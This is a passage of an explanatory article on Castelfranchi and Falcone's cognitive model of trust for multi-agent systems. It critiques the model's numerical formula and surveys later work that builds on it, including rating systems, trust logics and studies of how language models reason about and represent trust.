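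Multiplying strengths of belief can also lower trust simply because the trustor divides a belief into parts. Anna might divide Ben's ability into analysing the data and writing clearly, and feel as sure of each as she did of the whole. Multiplying 0.8 by 0.8 gives 0.64, so her trust falls although she has learned nothing about Ben. If these were probabilities, her estimates would be inconsistent, because two independent conditions that each have a 0.8 chance cannot have a 0.8 chance of both holding, but feelings of confidence need not follow that rule.

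By 2010 Castelfranchi and Falcone no longer insisted on multiplying the components. They allowed any function that "preserves monotonicity", meaning that a stronger belief in one component never lowers the overall degree of trust. This protects the model from objections to multiplication but makes it much less informative. Taking the smallest of Anna's values is monotonic and gives 0.8, so she should delegate, whereas the product gives 0.58, so she should not. An average is also monotonic, and it would give a fairly high score to a willing colleague with no ability. *A non-reductionist Approach to Trust*, by Castelfranchi, Falcone and Lorini, instead uses an ordering of possibilities and a notion of comparative trust. Multiplying the components, understood as conditional probabilities, is still the best choice if the quantification is to be principled and also guide an agent's decision.

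### Equal products

If we read the degree of trust as a probability, we can ask again whether trust is anything more than that. Suppose Anna can choose between a keen beginner, with ability 0.5 and willingness 0.9, and a reluctant expert, with ability 0.9 and willingness 0.5. If nothing in the circumstances can go wrong, her degree of trust in each is 0.45. Castelfranchi and Falcone argue that people may decide differently in cases with the same overall probability, and that such cases call for different remedies.

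Castelfranchi and Falcone are right that the beginner needs training and the expert needs a reason to care. Raising the beginner's ability from 0.5 to 0.7 increases Anna's trust to 0.63, while making the beginner perfectly willing increases it only to 0.5. For improvements of the same size, improving the weakest factor raises trust the most.

The components also help a trustor learn from results. In *Trust Dynamics* (2004), Castelfranchi and Falcone reject the idea that success always increases trust and failure always reduces it. The trustor first has to judge what caused the outcome. If Ben misses the deadline because the server failed, Anna should lower her estimate of the circumstances but not of Ben. If he meets it only because a colleague rescued him, she may reasonably trust him less.

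But this shows only that probabilities have causes, as Mr Brown's questions about the young man did. An engineer who calculates the chance that a machine will work also knows which part to repair, and nobody concludes that reliability is more than a probability. The same limit applies to the experiments in *Contract Nets for Evaluating Agent Trustworthiness* (Falcone, Pezzulo and colleagues, 2005), which compared artificial trustors that chose a trustee at random, by past performance alone, or by modelling ability, motivation and the effects of the environment. The last kind had the advantage. This is good evidence for modelling causes, but a trustor could use such a model just to estimate probabilities more accurately.

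Different decisions would be stronger evidence, but Castelfranchi and Falcone's decision rule does not produce them when the payoffs are the same, because the beginner and the expert both enter it as 0.45. Anna could have a good reason to prefer the beginner if the two would fail in different ways. The beginner might hand in a poor draft on Thursday that she can fix, while the expert might hand in nothing. She may also mind being let down more than being unlucky. Economists have found in experiments that people accept a given risk of bad luck more readily than an equal risk of being cheated. An expected-utility calculation can include both considerations, but it then requires the probability of each kind of failure, which a single degree of trust does not supply.

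Another solution is to set separate minimums. Falcone and Castelfranchi say in 2010 that the individual components must meet their own conditions, in addition to the condition on overall trust. If Anna requires at least 0.4 for ability and 0.6 for willingness, the beginner qualifies and the expert does not. The model then predicts different choices even when the products are equal, as the authors wanted. But the decision now requires checking the separate beliefs again after the formula has combined them into one number.

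## Later use of the model and recognition of the paper

Most trust models for multi-agent systems compute trust from records of past behaviour and ignore the trustee's mind, so surveys put Castelfranchi and Falcone's model in a small class. In *Review on Computational Trust and Reputation Models* (2005), Sabater and Sierra separated cognitive models, which build trust from beliefs and their strengths, from numerical ones, which do not represent beliefs or goals. Pinyol and Sabater-Mir applied this division to 25 models in *Computational trust and reputation models for open multi-agent systems* (2011). They classed 21 as numerical, two as mixed and two as purely cognitive, Castelfranchi and Falcone's model and a refinement of it called ForTrust. They cite the 1998 paper for Castelfranchi and Falcone's model, which they call the first cognitive trust model. In their view, nobody had previously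 modelled the internal components that lead one agent to trust another.

### Beliefs or ratings

The simplest alternative is a rating system like eBay's, as Pinyol and Sabater-Mir describe it. After each sale the buyer rates the seller 1, 0 or −1, and the sum of these ratings is the seller's reputation. This takes almost no computation, but it reacts slowly. A seller with 1,000 positive ratings who cheats the next 20 buyers still has a score of 980.

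Later systems are more sophisticated. Sporas counts only recent ratings. Dirichlet systems estimate how likely a seller is to earn each possible rating. A newcomer might start with a probability of 0.2 for each of five grades, and a good seller might later reach 0.6 for "very good". Regret combines an agent's own experience with other agents' impressions of the seller and the seller's group.

Suppose Ben's colleagues have rated eight of his last ten jobs as good. Anna can use this score to predict how he will do, but not to work out whether he failed twice because he lacked skill or because he lost interest. Castelfranchi and Falcone's model separates these causes, but to use it Anna has to find one value for Ben's ability and another for his persistence.

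Both surveys criticise the model on this point. Pinyol and Sabater-Mir object that it gives no details of how the trustor forms its beliefs. Ramchurn and colleagues complain that socio-cognitive models assume knowledge of other agents' motives, and that reasoning about so many factors can require a lot of computation. Castelfranchi and Falcone list the sources of belief but do not explain how a programmer could turn ten past jobs into an ability of 0.8. Ramchurn and colleagues suggest using learning and reputation models to form the core beliefs. Anna could, for example, collect separate ratings for the quality of Ben's work and for his punctuality. This combination is sensible, and it makes the two approaches less opposed than the surveys' categories imply.

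Ramchurn and colleagues also say that the approach is not grounded in rational choice. Castelfranchi and Falcone had suggested that a trustee who learns that someone trusts him may trust that person more in return. Ramchurn and colleagues reply that a program designed to maximise its utility has no reason to do this unless it gains something. This objection is fair for such programs, but not for people, on whom Castelfranchi and Falcone based their theory.

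Unlike Castelfranchi and Falcone's formula, Regret gives each trust value a separate measure of reliability. In an example from Pinyol and Sabater-Mir, one agent has a trust value of 0.6 with a reliability of 1, and another has a trust value of 0.8 with a reliability of 0.4. Regret does not determine which agent to choose, so Pinyol and Sabater-Mir hesitate to call it a trust model. They take from Castelfranchi and Falcone the idea that trust implies a decision to rely on someone, and reserve the term "trust model" for models that specify how to make that decision.

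### A logic without numbers

ForTrust, a French research project, set out to formalise Castelfranchi's theory, which project member Herzig described as among the best established accounts of trust. *Prolegomena for a logic of trust and reputation*, a 2008 workshop paper by Herzig, Lorini, Castelfranchi and seven others, cites the 1998 paper directly. A journal article, *A logic of trust and reputation*, followed in 2010.

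Herzig and colleagues think that reducing trust to a number loses important properties, so they define it by four conditions that either hold or do not. Agent i trusts agent j to do action α in order to achieve goal φ if all four hold:

| Condition | Formula | For Anna and Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Pref(i) Eventually φ | Anna prefers futures in which the report gets finished |
| Capability | Bel(i) ¬After(j:α) ⊥ | She believes that Ben can write the chapter |
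| Power | Bel(i) After(j:α) φ | She believes that if he writes it, the report will be finished |
| Intention | Bel(i) Pref(j) Does(j:α) ⊤ | She believes that he prefers to write it now |

"Bel" stands for belief and "Pref" for preference. "After(j:α) φ" means that φ is true after every possible performance of α by j. The symbol ⊥ stands for a contradiction, which is never true, so "After(j:α) ⊥" holds only if j cannot do α. Its negation therefore means that j can do α. The symbol ⊤ stands for something always true, so the last formula concerns only whether Ben prefers to act.

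The definition keeps the goal and the intention from the older theory, and splits competence into capability and power. It leaves out dependence, so Anna can trust Ben without needing him. It also leaves out persistence, which makes sense because the definition concerns an immediate action, so the intention has no time to lapse. Anna's arrangement with Ben runs until Friday, so it needs an intention that lasts longer than the one defined here.

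Herzig and colleagues also leave out the trustee's knowledge of his own power, but explain why it might be included. A thief can open a safe by entering the right combination, but does not really have the power to open it unless he knows the combination. This is a better argument for the self-confidence belief than the one from 2000, because it concerns what the trustee knows rather than how confident he feels.

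Removing the numbers has a serious drawback, because Anna must then believe that every possible way for Ben to write the chapter leads to a finished report. Few trustors are that sure. Herzig and colleagues mention a version in which the action need only make the goal more probable, but they set it aside for simplicity.

Herzig and colleagues' main addition is *dispositional* trust, the belief that someone would act if certain conditions held. They call trust in an action here and now *occurrent*. A customer can have dispositional trust in an online shop before wanting to buy anything. The customer believes that the shop will be able to send a product if the seller is well and has an address, that it will arrive if the address is correct and the post is not on strike, and that the seller will intend to send it once paid. The customer must also not rule out wanting the product one day.

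Herzig and colleagues prove one theorem, which connects the two kinds of trust. If the customer has dispositional trust, now wants the product, and believes that all the conditions hold, then the customer has occurrent trust. The proof uses the fact that whatever holds from now on also holds now. The customer therefore believes that if payment has arrived, the seller intends to send the product. Since the customer also believes that payment has arrived, the customer believes that the seller intends to send it. The same step works for capability and power. The theorem shows that the definitions fit together, but it does not test whether they describe trust correctly. The definitions also allow a customer to trust a seller whose conditions could never all hold at once. Herzig and colleagues acknowledge this and offer an extra clause to prevent it.

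The conditions for intention can include a motive. A seller might act because he believes the customer wants him to, or because he believes he has an obligation. Unlike the list from 2000, the logic can represent this difference, but whoever applies it still has to supply the condition.

Reputation has the same structure as dispositional trust, except that the beliefs belong to a group instead of one person. A group belief here is something the members publicly accept, though any of them may privately disagree. So Anna can know that Ben has a good reputation in the office without trusting him herself.

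The 2008 paper left the full semantics and axioms for later. A follow-up, *A simple logic of trust based on propositional assignments*, allows only actions that make a single statement true or false. With this restriction, the paper proves that its logic is complete, meaning that the rules can derive every valid formula, and gives a procedure for deciding which formulas are valid. In *From cognitive trust theories to computational trust*, Hübner, Lorini and colleagues built Castelfranchi and Falcone's model into a software agent with beliefs, desires and intentions, which shows that programmers can implement the theory, at least in a simplified form. They used the ART testbed, a standard test scenario for trust models.

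### Trust in a probabilistic game

Huang, Kwiatkowska and Olejnik (2019), in *Reasoning about Cognitive Trust in Stochastic Multiagent Systems*, reintroduced a quantitative treatment of trust. They wanted to help people decide how far to rely on robots and driverless cars, and they attributed a fatal crash of a Tesla on autopilot to the driver's excessive trust. They found Castelfranchi and Falcone's theory intuitive but not rigorous, and objected that earlier logical versions of it lacked quantities and a method of automatic checking.

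The logic PRTL* extends an existing logic for statements such as "with probability at least 0.9, the robot will eventually finish". It adds belief, goals, intentions and capability, and defines competence trust, disposition trust and dependence in terms of probabilistic belief. It keeps both the strong and the weak form of dependence from Castelfranchi and Falcone's model, but omits the fulfilment belief. PRTL* can express the claim that one agent will eventually trust another, to at least a given degree, to complete a task.

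They illustrate the system with a game. Alice has 10 dollars and Bob has 5. If Alice keeps her money, nothing changes. If she invests it with Bob, he turns the combined 15 dollars into 40, and then either shares the money equally or keeps it all. Alice should not invest if she is sure that Bob is purely selfish, because he would keep it all. But she may be unsure. PRTL* represents her view of him with a "preference function", which assigns probabilities to the goals and intentions he might have. If she thinks there is a 0.6 chance that he intends to share, investing gives her an expected 12 dollars, compared with 10 for keeping her money.

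PRTL* does not need the older formula's assumption of independence, because each step in the underlying game can depend on what has happened before. The agents' beliefs can also change with what they observe. But somebody still has to supply the preference functions, so the surveys' question about where the beliefs come from becomes a question about where those functions come from.

Huang and colleagues proved that the general problem of checking a PRTL* formula against a system is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can give the right answer in every case. This is because an agent's trust can depend on the whole history of events, and the number of possible histories is unlimited. They also identified restrictions on the logic and the system that make checking possible, and in some cases efficient. An engineer who wants a guarantee about trust therefore has to use a simpler model of the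 agents' mental states.

### Language models

If the beliefs are hard to obtain, perhaps a language model can infer them from what people say. Debnath, Cranefield and two colleagues, including Lorini, who had worked on the ForTrust logic, tested this idea in *Can LLMs Reason About Trust?* (2025). They gave GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B, Mixtral 8x7B and Gemma 2 9B a definition of trust drawn from Castelfranchi and Falcone, made up of willingness, competence and safety. Each model then read five invented conversations between a professor and Alex, a prospective doctoral student. After each conversation, the researchers asked the model about the pair's goals, the level of trust between them, and how the trustee could improve it. In another set of tests, the model played a supervisor or a student and planned how to win the other's trust.

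The first author wrote reference answers, and the researchers scored the models against them from 0 (entirely wrong) to 3 (a complete match). For the opening conversation, GPT-4o scored 14 out of 15, losing a point on willingness. It did less well on the conversation in which Alex has missed a second deadline, scoring only 1 out of 3 for safety. Gemma was the weakest overall. GPT-4o also attributed advice to the professor that he had not given.

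The results show that these models could apply a definition of trust to a simple dialogue. They do not support the definition, because the researchers put it in the prompt. One person's answers are also a weak standard, especially for something as subjective as how much two people trust each other. It is a pity that the prompt left out persistence, because Alex's missed deadlines could come from a lack of ability or a failure to keep to his intentions. All four models are now far behind the best available, so we can't infer much from their mistakes about what current models can do.

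In *Evaluating LLM Alignment With Human Trust Models* (2026), the same four researchers, Debnath, Cranefield and colleagues, then studied GPT-J-6B, an open model whose internal activity they could read. For each concept they studied, they had GPT-4o write 100 one-line stories that showed it and 100 that showed its opposite. In the stories for willingness, for example, a software engineer called Alice either wants to help her colleague Katherine or does not. They ran the stories through GPT-J and subtracted its average activity for the negative stories from its average for the positive ones, which gave a vector, a list of 4,096 numbers, for each concept.

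They compared the vector for trust with the vectors for concepts from five theories. Their measure, cosine similarity, is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposites. They counted a similarity above 0.6 as strong because only a fifth of the pairs in a separate set of 60 emotional concepts exceeded it. Three of the theories (Mayer's, McAllister's and McKnight's) come from research on organisations.

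| Theory | Number of concepts | Average similarity to trust | Concepts above 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Castelfranchi | 10 | 0.730 | 8 |
| Marsh | 9 | 0.697 | 7 |
| McAllister | 5 | 0.670 | 4 |
| McKnight | 6 | 0.664 | 5 |
| Mayer | 9 | 0.453 | 5 |

Debnath and colleagues conclude that GPT-J's representation of trust is closest to Castelfranchi's theory, but the theory's lead in average similarity is too fragile to support this. They list "expectation", which has a similarity of only 0.22, under Marsh and Mayer but not under Castelfranchi, although Castelfranchi and Falcone treat trust as partly an expectation. Adding it to Castelfranchi's list lowers the average to 0.684, below Marsh's. Counting the concepts above 0.6 does not support the conclusion either, because a count favours longer lists. McKnight has the highest proportion of concepts above 0.6, with five out of six.

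Dependence has a similarity of only 0.18, so the link that Castelfranchi and Falcone draw between trusting someone and needing them hardly appears in GPT-J. Benevolence scores −0.14, which is odd because many people consider it central to trust. The stories may have captured something other than the intended concept. The researchers acknowledge that they studied only one model and did not compare its representations with data from people.

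Neither study cites the 1998 paper. Both cite Castelfranchi and Falcone's 2010 book and their 2001 chapter, so they are evidence that the theory is still used, but not that the paper is.

### Nominations and awards

Falcone's CV lists *Principles of Trust for MAS* among 305 works nominated in the Millennium Project, a University of Minnesota effort to choose a hundred influential works in cognitive science. The public could nominate works, so nomination is a modest distinction. The paper is not in the final hundred.

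In 2013 Castelfranchi received the Influential Paper Award of the International Foundation for Autonomous Agents and Multiagent Systems (IFAAMAS), but for two other papers. *Principles of Trust for MAS* is not among the winners listed through 2026.
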